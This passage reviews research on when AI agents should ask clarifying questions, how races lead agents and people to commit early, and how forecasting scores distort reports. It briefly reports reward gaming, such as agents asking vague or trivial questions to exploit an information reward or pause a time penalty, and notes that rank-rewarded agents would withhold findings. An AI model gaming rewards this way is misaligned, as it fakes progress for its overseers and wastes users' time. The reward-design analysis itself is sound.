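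Berant and colleagues sampled many conversations for each question and each pair of penalties, and found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across all the question's possible meanings. They then trained the assistant on the best examples of that sequence. Averaging over the meanings avoids the problem with the cup-lifting agents that Sin and colleagues studied, where a lucky guess looked like a good decision.

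The table shows how often each model asked on the Louisville type of question.

| Model | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |

The trained model also adjusted sensibly to penalties for asking that it had not seen in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more as the penalty rose, so stating a penalty in the prompt can fail, as stating payoffs for abstaining did. Gemini 3 Flash correctly asked less. The trained model adjusted much better on average than in individual cases. On questions where raising α from 0 to 20 changed the best action, it made the right change only 45% of the time.

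*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has the model calculate each time whether a question is worth asking, with no extra training. The model lists what the user might want, gives each possibility a probability, and simulates the replies to several candidate questions. It asks the best question only if the expected gain exceeds the penalty for asking. Across four tasks, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. Because it weighs payoffs as well as confidence, the model can ask more questions before a medical diagnosis worth 10 than before a guess worth 1.

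The method looks only one question ahead, so it can stop asking too early. With 100 equally likely animals, a question that halves the list raises the chance of a right guess from 1% to 2%. If a right guess earns a reward of 1, the method would ask no questions when the penalty per question is above 0.01, even though seven questions are enough to identify the animal.

### Learning to ask a second question

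Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, tested whether models ask enough questions in a simulated shop. A customer mentions "that jacket" when several are in view, and the assistant can ask up to three questions, each about one attribute, such as brand or position. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and each question subtracts 0.1. With two jackets left, guessing earns 0 on average, while asking a question that separates them and then answering correctly earns 0.9.

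An untrained 7-billion-parameter model asked a question in 51.9% of the conversations that didn't need one and failed to ask in 73.9% of those that did. Its average reward was 0.486, below the 0.584 it would have earned by never asking. Most of its questions were offers to add an item to the cart or help with something else, so counting them would have been a misleading way to measure how well it sought clarification.

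The model had an average reward of 0.938 after learning from the choices of an ideal questioner. Khebour and Krishnaswamy then trained it further with GRPO. In one of five runs, it stopped asking second questions, and by the end it answered after a single question in 84% of the conversations that needed more. Its average reward was still 0.881, because fewer than a tenth of the conversations needed a second question. Their version of GRPO gives every turn of a conversation the same credit, whether or not the turn was useful.

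The paper's own method, BACE, keeps the model that writes the questions and answers fixed and trains only a small component that chooses between asking and answering. All five runs ended at about 0.940, hardly better than the starting model. But when it started from a weaker model that scored 0.908, BACE reached 0.945.

The task was easy in one respect, since the assistant saw a list of the items the customer might mean and didn't need to ask if the list had only one item. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to notice for themselves that something was missing. Each task had three to five hidden gaps, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" with no definition of "quick". Four leading models of early 2026 solved 86 to 91% of database tasks when they had all the information, but only 5 to 39% when they had to decide what to ask.

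Many gaps became visible only after the agent had started work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of them when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description. A large penalty for exploring can therefore reduce useful questions, even if asking carries no penalty. Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward for asking relevant questions and covering more of the gaps. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in the domain it had not trained on.

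### Budgets and bonuses

A designer who doesn't know how large the penalty for a question should be can limit the average number of questions instead. Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, used such a limit to train a 7-billion-parameter coding model on programming tasks with ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete instructions. During training, the penalty for each question rises when the model exceeds the limit and falls when it stays below. They count each request separately, so the model can't reduce the penalty by packing several into one message.

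| Budget per task | Questions asked per task | Tests passed (two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.86 | 69.0% |
| 0.5 | about 0.45 | 68.3%, 71.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.72 to 0.78 | 74.8%, 76.1% |
| 1.0 | about 0.86 | 76.4%, 77.8% |

With a budget of 0.75, the model asked less than before training and wrote better programs. Budgets of 0 and 0.25 gave worse results than no training, and budgets above 1.0 brought no further gain.

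Training also improved the model's programming, so comparing the trained model with the untrained one exaggerates the benefit of better questions. Comparing trained models with each other is fairer. Raising the budget from 0.5 to 1.0 added about 0.4 questions per task and increased the share of tests passed by 7 points, or about 17 points per added question. This estimate is rough, because runs with the same budget differed by up to 3.6 points. The larger budget is better only for a user who would accept one more interruption for a gain of about 17 points.

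Some designers reward the agent for asking. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, add 0.3 to the reward if the model asks about an ambiguous query, and subtract 0.3 if it fails to ask about one or asks about a clear one. The reward for each question also increases with how much the reply raises the probability that a fixed copy of the model gives to the right answer. On questions about financial tables, the trained model asked about 87% of ambiguous queries and 26% of clear ones. Only about 16% of the queries in this data set were ambiguous, which implies that around 60% of the conversations in which the model asked something needed no question.

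*InfoPO* (2026) describes another loophole in rewarding agents for gathering information. A vague question such as "Could you tell me more?" can draw a long reply that changes what the agent does next without supplying the missing fact. The paper therefore compares vague questions with specific ones that drew equally long replies.

### Stopping the clock

None of these training rewards penalized the time users took to reply. The penalty depended on the number of questions, and the simulated users answered immediately.

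Pausing the discount while the agent waits for a reply can change whether it asks. In the earlier example of an action with a 20% chance of harm, if the discount factor is 0.9 per minute and the person replies after ten minutes, the wait multiplies the payoff by about 0.35. Asking is then worth 0.28, less than the 0.4 from acting alone, so the agent doesn't ask. If discounting pauses during the wait, asking is worth the full 0.8, so the agent asks.

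But then the agent should ask whenever it has any doubt. If each action has a 1% chance of harm, a person has to answer 100 questions, on average, to prevent one loss of 2. A fixed penalty for each question solves this. With a penalty of 0.05, the agent asks only when the chance of harm is above 2.5%, however slowly the person replies.

Results with software tools suggest that an agent may ask far too often if its reward includes no penalty for asking. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a chemistry agent earned reward for making all the tool calls a question needed and lost nothing for extra ones. It made 18.3 calls per question when 3.15 were needed, and in 97% of episodes it used up its allowance without giving an answer. Adding a reward term for avoiding unneeded calls fixed the problem.

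The time penalty should pause while the agent waits for a person's answer only if waiting does no harm. If a fire is spreading, for example, delay should be penalized no matter who causes it. The agent's own steps should still be penalized while a question is pending, or it could ask something trivial and then search without penalty.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses four separate penalties: one for each period a task remains unfinished, one for each search, one for notifying the person and one for the person's time in answering. The agent can keep working or searching after it asks, and can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

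In one example, a search carries a penalty of 0.1 and everything else carries a penalty of 1. The person is available half the time, and one search has a 50% chance of finding the missing fact. If the agent has nothing else to do, its average total penalty is 3.1 if it searches first and 3.3 if it asks at once. If it also has one period of other work to finish, asking at once becomes slightly better, at 3.55 against 3.6, because the person can answer while the agent works. The busier agent should therefore ask sooner, although the person then has to answer 75% of the time instead of 50%. This advantage disappears if the agent stops working while it waits for the reply.

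The penalty for asking a question should also include the delay it causes other agents that need the same person. Suppose two agents can do nothing until a manager answers, and the manager is free half the time. The second agent waits two extra periods on average, so if each period of its delay adds a penalty of 1, sharing the manager adds 2 to the total. Wang and colleagues found that a policy that ignores this effect asks too often and searches too little. A policy that estimated the delay for each pair of tasks reduced the total penalty by 18 to 31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask.

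### Help that replaces learning

Help can also do damage during training if a model earns as much reward for solving a problem with help as for solving it alone. In *SocraticPO*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter student model on undergraduate science questions. After each wrong answer, a teacher model read the attempt and gave a hint, and the student tried again.

A correct answer on the first attempt earned a reward of 1. On a later attempt, it earned the average reward of all earlier attempts in the same batch. If 60 of 100 students answered correctly on the first attempt, a correct second answer earned 0.6. If 20 of the other 40 then answered correctly, a correct third answer earned (60 + 20 × 0.6)/140, or about 0.51.

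The table shows the student's average accuracy after training. Ordinary reinforcement learning without a teacher gave 73.9%.

| Reward for a right answer after help | Teacher of the student's own size | Much larger teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 71.9% | 70.6% |
| Multiplied by 0.8 for each round of help | 74.1% | 72.6% |
| Average of earlier attempts | 75.0% | 76.2% |

With full reward for assisted answers, the student did worse than if it had never had a teacher, and the better teacher hurt it more. It quickly became good at answering after a hint, but its unaided answers lagged behind. With the reduced reward, the better teacher gave the best result. This is good evidence that some time pressure helps, since the assisted successes were also the later ones.

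The hints arrived automatically after a wrong answer, so the experiment doesn't test whether a student would ask for too much help. Gul and colleagues' agents, which learned to ask a perfect helper about everything, are closer to that case. The student could also learn to answer the science questions alone, but training can't teach an agent whether the owner of a particular file still needs it. A lower reward for asking about the file would only encourage the agent to guess.

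## When the prize goes to whoever commits first

In the schedules so far, the designer set the penalty for delay. In a race for a single prize, the rivals determine it, because an agent that gathers more evidence may lose the prize to someone who commits in the meantime. Committing early to avoid this is called preemption. It tends to spread, because when one agent commits sooner, waiting becomes riskier for the others, which gives them reason to commit sooner too.

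In quiz bowl, a player who would be certain to answer correctly by waiting until the end of the question should interrupt only when more than 86% sure, counting points from the follow-up questions. If the opposing team has a 40% chance of answering correctly first, waiting is worth 15 points instead of 25, and the threshold falls to 57%.

### A race between two agents

Suppose two agents are looking for the same software fault. Each can check up to two logs without penalty. An agent's answer is right 50% of the time with no checks, 75% after one and 90% after two, so an agent working alone would check both. In the race, the first agent to answer earns 1 if it is right, the other earns nothing, and a coin toss settles ties. The table shows an agent's average reward.

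| Agent's looks | Rival doesn't look | Rival looks once | Rival looks twice | No rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One | 0 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Two | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

If both agents look twice, each earns 0.45, but either could earn 0.75 by looking only once. If both look once, either could do better by guessing immediately. Both end up guessing and earn 0.25 each, and the winning answer is wrong half the time. Neither can do better by changing its strategy alone, because an agent that looks while its rival guesses earns nothing.

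The result depends on the reward for answering second. If the second agent to answer earns 0.5 for a right answer, both agents look once.

### Wald's problem with a rival

Bai adds a second player to Wald's problem of when to stop gathering evidence. Each player can launch a risky project or drop it for a payoff of 0. A good project pays more to whoever launches first, and a bad one loses money, more so for whoever launches second. Neither player sees what the other has found or done. Players occasionally find conclusive evidence about the project, and they tend to find it sooner if the project is bad than if it is good, so a player who has found nothing becomes more optimistic.

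For a player who is ready to launch, the price of waiting per unit of time is

c + p × h_good × Δ_good + (1 − p) × h_bad × Δ_bad

Here c is the cost of research, p is the chance that the project is good, h is the rate at which the rival launches a project of that kind, and Δ is the gap between first and second place. Even if c is zero, the other two terms remain.

A player with no rival does best with a fixed cutoff for launching. This no longer works when there is a rival, because a rival who could predict the launch would launch just before it. In one equilibrium (a pair of plans where neither player can do better by changing only their own), both gather evidence for a while and then launch at a random time.

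In Bai's two-period example, a good project pays 1 to the first player to launch and 0.3 to the second, and a bad one loses 1 or 1.7. A player without a rival should do the research unless it is already about 97% sure that the project is good. Against a rival who will also do the research, it should launch immediately if it is more than about 59% sure.

In the full model, a larger gap makes it harder for both players to gather evidence. When research costs almost nothing, they can do so in equilibrium only if

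p/(1 − p) < (b/a) × L / ((N − 1) × Δ)

where p is the initial chance that the project is good, b/a is how many times faster bad news arrives than good news, L is the loss from launching a bad project first, N is the number of players and Δ is the gap for a good project. With b/a at 1.5 and L at 1, two players can both gather evidence if p is below 86% when the gap is 0.25, and below 75% when it is 0.5. With 11 players and a gap of 0.5, the limit is 23%. Optimistic players rush because they expect their rivals to launch too.

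If the gap is so large that coming second is worse than dropping the project, there is also an equilibrium with a time limit on research:

T = (1/a) × ln(Δ/(Δ − R))

Suppose the first prize for a good project, R, is 1, and good news about a good project arrives at a rate, a, of once every 10 weeks on average. With a gap of 1.5, players who have found nothing drop the project after 11 weeks, because the risk of coming second has become too great. With a gap of 4, they drop it after about 3 weeks. In this case a larger gap makes players give up sooner rather than launch on weak evidence.

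The limit stays above zero no matter how large the gap is. Players gather no evidence when they also expect the rival to launch immediately. Launching second would then lose money whether the project is good or bad, so nothing they could learn would change their decision.

### Racing against a recorded rival

Tiokhin and Derex tested preemption on 260 students in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (2019). Each student saw a grid of 25 hidden tiles, uncovered as many as they liked, and guessed whether more tiles were yellow or blue. Students gained 15 cents for a right guess and lost 15 cents for a wrong one.

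Half the students played alone for 20 minutes and tried to solve as many grids as they could. The others played the same grids against the recorded times and guesses of an earlier solo player. If the recorded player had already guessed correctly, the student's own guess neither earned nor lost anything.

Students in the race uncovered 3.7 fewer tiles per grid, and their accuracy was 7 percentage points lower. In a second version, students had to solve an arithmetic problem before each tile, so they could also get ahead by working faster. Tiokhin and Derex found no sign that they worked faster. Students in this race uncovered 3.1 fewer tiles, and their accuracy was again 7 points lower.

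This is strong evidence that a race can cause people to gather less evidence, especially since the solo players also had a reason to hurry. It is weaker evidence that the students chose badly, because guessing slightly earlier is the best response to a careful rival, and Tiokhin and Derex found no evidence that racing students earned less per minute. Guessing early would instead harm whoever relied on their answers.

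The best response to a hasty rival depends on what happens after a wrong guess. In the tile game, a wrong guess left the prize open, so a student facing a hasty rival did best to uncover many tiles. In *Rivals in the dark*, a competitor who chooses first can take the better option. In simulations, minimal search did best when rivals were likely to choose quickly, and people facing competition searched much less than people choosing alone.

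### When competition did not reduce evidence

A contest can reward relative performance without letting anyone take a prize by moving first. Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2024), in *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards*, studied this case with 400 students. Each student turned over between 5 and 15 of 15 face-down cards, then predicted whether most of the 15 were red or green. Students could turn over 100 cards in each block, so turning over fewer per prediction let them make more predictions. Their score was the number of right predictions minus the number of wrong ones.

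Some students earned $1.50 per point. Others competed in groups of five, where the top scorer earned $2.50 per point, the bottom scorer $0.50 and the rest $1.50. Within each pay scheme, some students saw nothing about the others in their group, while the rest saw how many cards the others had turned over, the others' scores, or both.

Competition had no reliable effect overall. Among students who saw no information about their peers, those who competed made 1.15 fewer predictions per block, so they gathered more evidence for each one. This result is weak, with a p-value of 0.09 and only 45 students under each pay scheme. Among students who saw some information about their peers, competition added about one prediction per block (p = 0.01).

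Gathering less evidence was also the better strategy in this game. Turning over 5 cards gives a 70.7% chance of being right and earns an average of about 8.3 points per 100 cards. Turning over all 15 guarantees a right answer but earns only about 6.7. The average student turned over about seven, so the competitors in Brookins and colleagues' study who saw how others were doing moved closer to the strategy with the highest expected score. A drop in evidence gathering under competition therefore does not by itself show premature commitment.

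### Rushed protein structures

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) draws its evidence from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where biologists deposit the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The archive gives each structure objective quality scores, such as how well the proposed model fits the experimental data. It also records when each team collected its data and submitted its result.

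Hill and Stein studied 20,434 newly solved structures and predicted how often other scientists would cite each one, using only facts known before the work began. Among ordinary university and company labs, structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were about 60% more likely to be in a race between teams than those at the 10th. The labs finished the more promising structures about two and a half months (11%) sooner, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

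Promising proteins might be harder to solve, which could explain the quality gap, but controlling for their size reduced the gap by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also compared the labs with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to map many kinds of protein and publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. These groups spent slightly longer on promising structures, and their quality gap was smaller. From this comparison, Hill and Stein attribute about 0.4 standard deviations of the labs' quality gap to competition. They consider this estimate conservative because the structural-genomics groups may also care somewhat about being first.

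The structural-genomics groups also took 0.6 years per structure on average, compared with 1.7 for the other labs, partly because they seldom wrote papers. The quality of their work was similar to the other labs' on less promising structures and better on promising ones. So a short project is not in itself a sign of rushed work.

In a survey experiment, 309 structural biologists imagined a project with promising early results. They expected to take 17 months to finish if they were told that a rival was very unlikely, and 11 months if they were told that a rival was very likely. Those told that a rival was very likely also planned slightly fewer quality checks, scoring 3.4% lower on a combined index. A larger survey, with 8,237 responses, found the same pattern in most of the other fields it covered.

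Other teams later repaired most of the lost quality, but usually by repeating the experiment from scratch. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The estimate leaves out the benefit of having a rough structure sooner, so it doesn't show whether racing did more harm than good.

### Making a race less hasty

The most direct remedy is to reward a close second. In the two-agent example, a second prize of 0.75 makes looking twice the best choice whatever the rival does. In Hill and Stein's theoretical model, scientists also spend longer on a project when the rewards for first and second place are closer.

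The journals *eLife* and *PLOS Biology* have adopted a version of this called scoop protection, which lets researchers publish a finding that the same journal has already published from someone else. Tiokhin and Derex describe the policy but give no figures on its effect. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that structural biology teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish, though they received less attention than the winners. Labs still rushed, so partial credit for second place may not be enough to prevent rushing. A second prize also rewards duplicated work, and the designer has to prevent the second agent from copying the first agent's answer.

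Penalizing wrong answers is another option. Suppose the second agent in the example earns nothing again, but the first to answer loses 1 if it is wrong. Looking once is then a stable choice for both agents, but looking twice is not, because one of them could gain by answering a step earlier. This fits the tile game, where students rushed even though they lost as much for a wrong guess as they earned for a right one.

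With a penalty above 1.5, it is stable for both agents to look twice. But if each expects the other to look once, looking once is also stable until the penalty reaches 3, when answering after one look earns nothing on average. A second prize of 0.75 avoids this problem because it rewards an agent for looking twice even when its rival looks once. Large penalties may also lead agents to abstain, as in the earlier examples without a rival.

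A third remedy is to require more time or resources to start each attempt. In the earlier example of an agent working through a queue of server faults, a longer setup time made it worthwhile to gather more evidence about each fault. Likewise, if each new prediction in the card game used up three extra cards, turning over all 15 would be worth about 5.6 points per block, compared with about 5.2 for turning over 5. Making projects harder to start can also keep some rivals out of a race, and in Hill and Stein's model, scientists work longer on a project when a competitor is less likely to enter. So far this argument rests on models, and the obvious drawback is that agents will attempt fewer tasks.

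Hiding rivals' progress is less dependable. It might have helped in the card game, where competitors gathered less evidence when they could see how others were doing. But Bai argues that in a race for a single prize, players have more reason to preempt when they can't see whether a rival has already acted.

### From people to trained agents

None of these studies trained an agent, so applying their findings to competing agents is an inference. The incentive to commit first comes from the payoffs, so an agent trained to maximize reward would face it just as a person does.

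The effect could be larger for agents trained against each other. The recorded rivals in the tile game couldn't respond, so Tiokhin and Derex measured how people react to a careful rival, not what happens when both sides keep adjusting. In the two-agent example, both agents end up guessing if they keep adjusting. An agent that looks first then earns nothing, however well it uses what it finds, so training doesn't reinforce looking. Norman and Clune's agents stopped exploring for a similar reason.

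Reactions that depend on human motives are less likely to carry over. Students in the card game may have responded to other people's scores partly out of pride. An agent rewarded only for its own score has no such motive, but one rewarded by rank could learn to take more risks when it sees it is behind.

When a reward includes a speed bonus, group normalization can also push a language model to answer faster than its own other attempts. As the answers get faster, so does the group's average, so the pressure to speed up continues.

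A designer could measure how a race affects an agent by training it on the same tasks in three settings: alone, against recorded rivals, and against copies that are also learning. Comparing the first two would show how the agent responds to a fixed rival, and comparing the last two would show how much further its behavior shifts when its rivals adapt too.

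## What timed forecasting tournaments show

In a race for a single prize, an agent that answers early gives up whatever it would have learned by waiting. A forecasting tournament can reward early answers without this loss, because forecasters can keep gathering evidence and revise their forecasts.

Whether a tournament rewards early forecasts depends on how it scores the days before a person's first forecast. Suppose a question is open for ten days and the event then happens. Ana forecasts 60% for the first five days and 90% for the last five. Ben waits five days and then forecasts 90%. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Here a 60% forecast scores 0.16 and a 90% forecast scores 0.01.

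| How the tournament scores Ben's five missing days | Ana's average | Ben's average |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves them out | 0.085 | 0.01 |
| As a forecast of 50% | 0.085 | 0.13 |
| As the crowd's forecast, here 70% | 0.085 | 0.05 |

From the sixth day on, the two forecasts are identical. Before that, only Ana gave any information, but Ben wins under two of the three rules.

### Days without a forecast

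Scoring people only on the days when they have a forecast rewards them for waiting until a question is nearly settled. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that someone with an average Brier score of p(1 − p) should forecast only when the probability is below p or above 1 − p. With an average of 0.09, that means below 10% or above 90%. Forecasting on a less certain question worsens their expected average, even if they know the exact probability.

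Metaculus avoids this by counting missing days as 0, but the meaning of 0 depends on the score. A missing day counts as a 50% forecast under the Baseline score, which compares forecasts with 50%, and as average performance under the Peer score, which compares them with other people's forecasts. If everyone else forecasts 70% and the event happens, Ana's 60% forecast gets a Peer score of 100 × (ln 0.6 − ln 0.7), or about −15, for each early day, while Ben gets 0 for the same days.

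Good Judgment Open, another public platform, used a similar comparison when Sempere and Lawsen examined it. The platform subtracted the crowd's Brier score from the forecaster's and multiplied the difference by the share of time the forecaster had an active forecast, so a day without a forecast counted as a tie with the crowd.

These comparisons create a different problem because people can copy the crowd's forecast. Sempere and Lawsen show that repeating the crowd's average never scores worse than leaving a question blank, even for someone who knows nothing about it. Copied forecasts add no information, and they slow the crowd's response to news because people who copy seldom come back to update. Metaculus therefore hides the crowd's forecast at first. But forecasters who expect to do worse than average while it is hidden now do better by waiting until it appears.

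In 2024, Metaculus increased the penalty for joining a tournament late. Sylvain's *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* explains that new tournaments no longer use coverage. They add up each person's Peer scores and divide the prize money in proportion to the square of the total. Someone who joins halfway through earns half the total of an equally good forecaster who starts on time, and so about a quarter of the prize, compared with about 39% before. In Sylvain's example, the two win $190 and $762. The scoring steeply penalizes delay but not gathering evidence, since a forecaster can start early and keep researching for as long as the question is open.

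### Should late errors count more?

Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, argue that a tournament should also give more weight to later days. Forecasting usually gets easier as a question nears its end, because more and better information comes in. They cite studies by Himmelstein and colleagues and by Moore and colleagues in which accuracy rose over time, but concede that accuracy can fall when people have too much to read or pay attention to the wrong things. An error on the last day is therefore stronger evidence of poor judgment than an error on the first. They add that someone who was right early and wrong late probably got the early forecasts right by luck.

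Their preferred score counts missing days as an uninformed forecast and weights each day by its number, so the tenth day counts ten times as much as the first. Ana then averages 0.051 and Ben 0.075. Ben still loses, but the weights nearly halve his penalty for starting late, from 0.045 to 0.025. The weights have a larger effect on the gap between Ana and a third forecaster, who gives 90% for five days and then drops to 60%. The two tie at 0.085 with equal weights, but the third forecaster averages 0.119 with the new ones.

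This is a sensible way to measure skill, but it may be a poor way to reward useful forecasts. If a company has to order supplies on the third day, only that day's forecast matters. Schuler and colleagues answer a similar objection by saying, correctly, that lucky early forecasts won't help anyone consistently, but luck averages out over many questions whatever the weights. A designer who wants useful forecasts should give the most weight to the days when someone will act on them. Honest forecasting remains the best policy under any weights that are fixed in advance and don't depend on the outcome.

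Schuler and colleagues compared the ordinary Brier score, which leaves out missing days, with several scores that fill them in. They used data from the Good Judgment Project, a research team in a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. The data covered 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions, which were open for 112 days on average. On a scale where 1 means full agreement, agreement between the ordinary score and the others was 0.63 to 0.69. Agreement among the others was 0.94 to 1.00, whether or not they gave later days more weight. So the rankings changed mainly because of how the scores treated missing days, and the weights made little difference.

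The change also affected conclusions about what makes people better forecasters. Training in probability and working in teams were associated with slightly better ordinary Brier scores, but with no reliable improvement in scores when missing days were filled in. These forecasters may have become more accurate without starting any sooner, or the effect may have been too small to detect once everyone had the same filled-in score on many days.

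Teams of "superforecasters", the top 2% from earlier rounds, stood out under every score. Their advantage was about 50% larger under the linear weights than under the ordinary Brier score, and Schuler and colleagues give this as one of their main reasons for recommending those weights. The argument is a little circular, since the superforecasters had already been picked using another score, and favoring them doesn't necessarily make a score better.

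In simulations with 200 forecasters of known skill, the scores that fill in missing days generally tracked skill better than the ordinary Brier score did. But Schuler and colleagues had assumed that skilled forecasters tend to start early and update often. When they removed the links between skill and these habits, the recommended score's linear weights had no advantage over the ordinary score. A tournament that uses these weights will therefore underrate a good forecaster who is too busy to start on time. If every competitor is a program that forecasts each question the moment it opens, there are no missing days and the main difference between the scores disappears.

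### Prizes for the top ranks

A well-designed score can still encourage bad forecasts if only the top few places win prizes. On a question with a 60% chance, someone who forecasts 100% from the first day will average a Brier score of 0.40, worse than the 0.24 an honest forecaster will average. But 60% of the time the gamble produces a perfect score and beats every honest rival. In a tournament that averages scores over time, the gamble works best on the first day, because the extreme forecast then counts for longest. This incentive resembles preemption in a race, except that the forecaster gains by claiming certainty too soon rather than by ending the search.

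Sempere and Lawsen simulated a forecaster who knew the true distribution behind each of five numerical questions and competed against 30 less accurate rivals. With honest forecasts, this forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, not much more than the 10% expected by chance. Distorting one forecast raised the figure to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. Distorting any one forecast helped much less when there were about ten questions or more.

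Two suggested ways to discourage gambling are scoring over many questions and holding a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets. Metaculus's rule of squaring the total is a compromise that still rewards gambling a little, because the expected square of a total is its average squared plus its variance. Weak forecasters have far more reason to gamble than strong ones. A standard deviation of 100 points doubles the expected square for someone who expects a total of 100, but raises it by less than 1% for someone who expects 1,200.

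Ranking forecasters also discourages them from sharing evidence. A top-ten Metaculus forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen about commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realizing it was better not to share. Agents rewarded for their rank would have the same reason to keep their search results to themselves.

### Questions that can end early

Suppose forecasters must predict whether a prime minister will leave office this year. The answer could become Yes tomorrow, but it can't become No until the year ends. A scoring rule can easily give more weight to one of these outcomes than to the other, and honest forecasting is then no longer the best way to score well.

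Say an error counts w₁ times if the event happens and w₀ times if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is p and reports G expects a loss of

w₁ × p × (1 − G)² + w₀ × (1 − p) × G²

which is smallest at

G = w₁p / (w₁p + w₀(1 − p))

This equals p only if the weights are equal or the forecaster is certain.

Good Judgment Open averaged each forecaster's score from the opening of a question to its end, whenever that came. Sempere and Lawsen work through a question with a 10% chance of a Yes after two weeks and otherwise a No after a year. If the answer is Yes, the forecast for the first two weeks makes up the whole average, so w₁ is 1. If the answer is No, it makes up only two weeks out of 52, so w₀ is 0.038. The best report is 74%, although the forecaster believes 10%. For a 1% chance that something happens on the first day of a two-year question, the best report is about 88%. (The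 paper prints 99.86%, which results from entering 1% as 1.)

The remedy is to divide by the question's scheduled length instead of its actual length. Metaculus does this by scoring each day between an early resolution and the scheduled close as 0. The first two weeks then carry the same weight whether or not the question resolves early, and 10% is again the best report. However, people who were right about an early event get a surprisingly small score, and an entry on the Metaculus help page explains why.

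Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had raised the flaw with the intelligence agency during the original tournament, but that other participants voted against a correction. Its private platform for superforecasters uses a sound rule. The scores that Schuler and colleagues propose would have the same flaw if a designer stopped averaging them when a question resolved early, so the average should run to the question's scheduled close.

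### When forecasters are impatient

Fixing the average doesn't change when people receive their scores. Most platforms score a forecast soon after the answer is known, so people are rewarded sooner for correctly forecasting an early event. Hoga and Lehmann (2026) show in *Time preference effects in forecasting* that this timing alone gives impatient people a reason to overstate the chance of early events.

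Their example is a series in which the first team to win two games takes the match. The home team has won the first game. Let p be its chance of winning the series and e its chance of winning the second game, which would end the series at once. The forecaster values a score received after the second game 1 + r times as much as one received after the third. An error then counts 1 + r times if the home team wins early and once if it wins late. It also counts once if the home team loses, because that takes all three games. The expected loss is

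(e(1 + r) + p − e) × (1 − G)² + (1 − p) × G²

The first bracket simplifies to p + er, and the loss is smallest at

G = (p + er) / (1 + er)

If each game is a coin toss, e is 50% and p is 75%. A forecaster who values the earlier score 10% more should report 76%, and one who values it 50% more should report 80%. If the question is whether the visitors will win, the same forecasters should report 24% and 20% instead of 25%, because the visitors can lose early but can't win early. When a question could be settled early in either direction, the distortion may raise or lower the forecast.

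A forecast of when something will happen has the same problem. Such a forecast gives a chance F(t) that the event will have happened by each time t. A standard way to score it adds up the squared gap, at every moment, between that chance and whether the event has in fact happened. Hoga and Lehmann prove that for a forecaster who discounts at a rate r, the best report is

G(t) = F(t) × E[e^(−rT) | T ≤ t] / E[e^(−rT)]

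where T is the time of the event. The fraction is never below 1, so the report never understates how soon the event will come. If the event is equally likely at any moment in the coming year, the honest chance for the first six months is 50%. Someone who values a score in a year at 90% of a score today should report about 51%, and someone who values it at 37% should report 62%. With extreme impatience, the best report puts all the probability on the earliest possible moment.

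This kind of impatience does exist. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading forecaster on the platform CSET-Foretell on a question about antitrust suits against large technology companies. The forecaster wrote that a Yes would bring a lot of points, while a No would probably take five years to resolve, by which time the forecaster wouldn't care.

### The evidence from Metaculus

To see whether impatience affects forecasts in practice, Hoga and Lehmann sorted 2,005 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus by hand:

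- 775 had a fixed date for the answer, such as whether the winner of the men's 100 meters at the Paris Olympics would break the Olympic record
- 798 could become Yes early but not No, such as whether Emmanuel Macron would dissolve the French National Assembly before the end of his term
- 197 could become No early but not Yes
- 235 could go either way or were unclear

The sample excludes questions that might still have been open when the data were collected in August 2024. Otherwise it would have included events that happened surprisingly early but not similar events that were still pending.

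The main analysis used about 216,000 forecasts from 202 people, each of whom had forecast at least 40 questions with fixed dates and 40 that could become Yes early. Hoga and Lehmann compared how often events happened with the probabilities given, separately for each person, so the results can't be explained by different people choosing different kinds of question. They also weighted the questions so that both kinds covered similar topics, since elections have fixed dates and wars don't.

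The table shows the average forecast that their fitted lines imply for events that happen with a given frequency.

| How often such events happen | Forecast if the date is fixed | Forecast if it can happen early |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 15% |
| 30% | 33% | 36% |
| 50% | 52% | 58% |
| 70% | 70% | 79% |
| 90% | 89% | 100% |

People's probabilities were close to accurate on questions with fixed dates but clearly too high for events that could happen early. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it hardly changed when Hoga and Lehmann adjusted for topics or kept only one forecast per person for each question. Its effect on overall accuracy was modest, as systematic error added about 0.011 to the Brier score on questions that could end early and 0.002 on the others.

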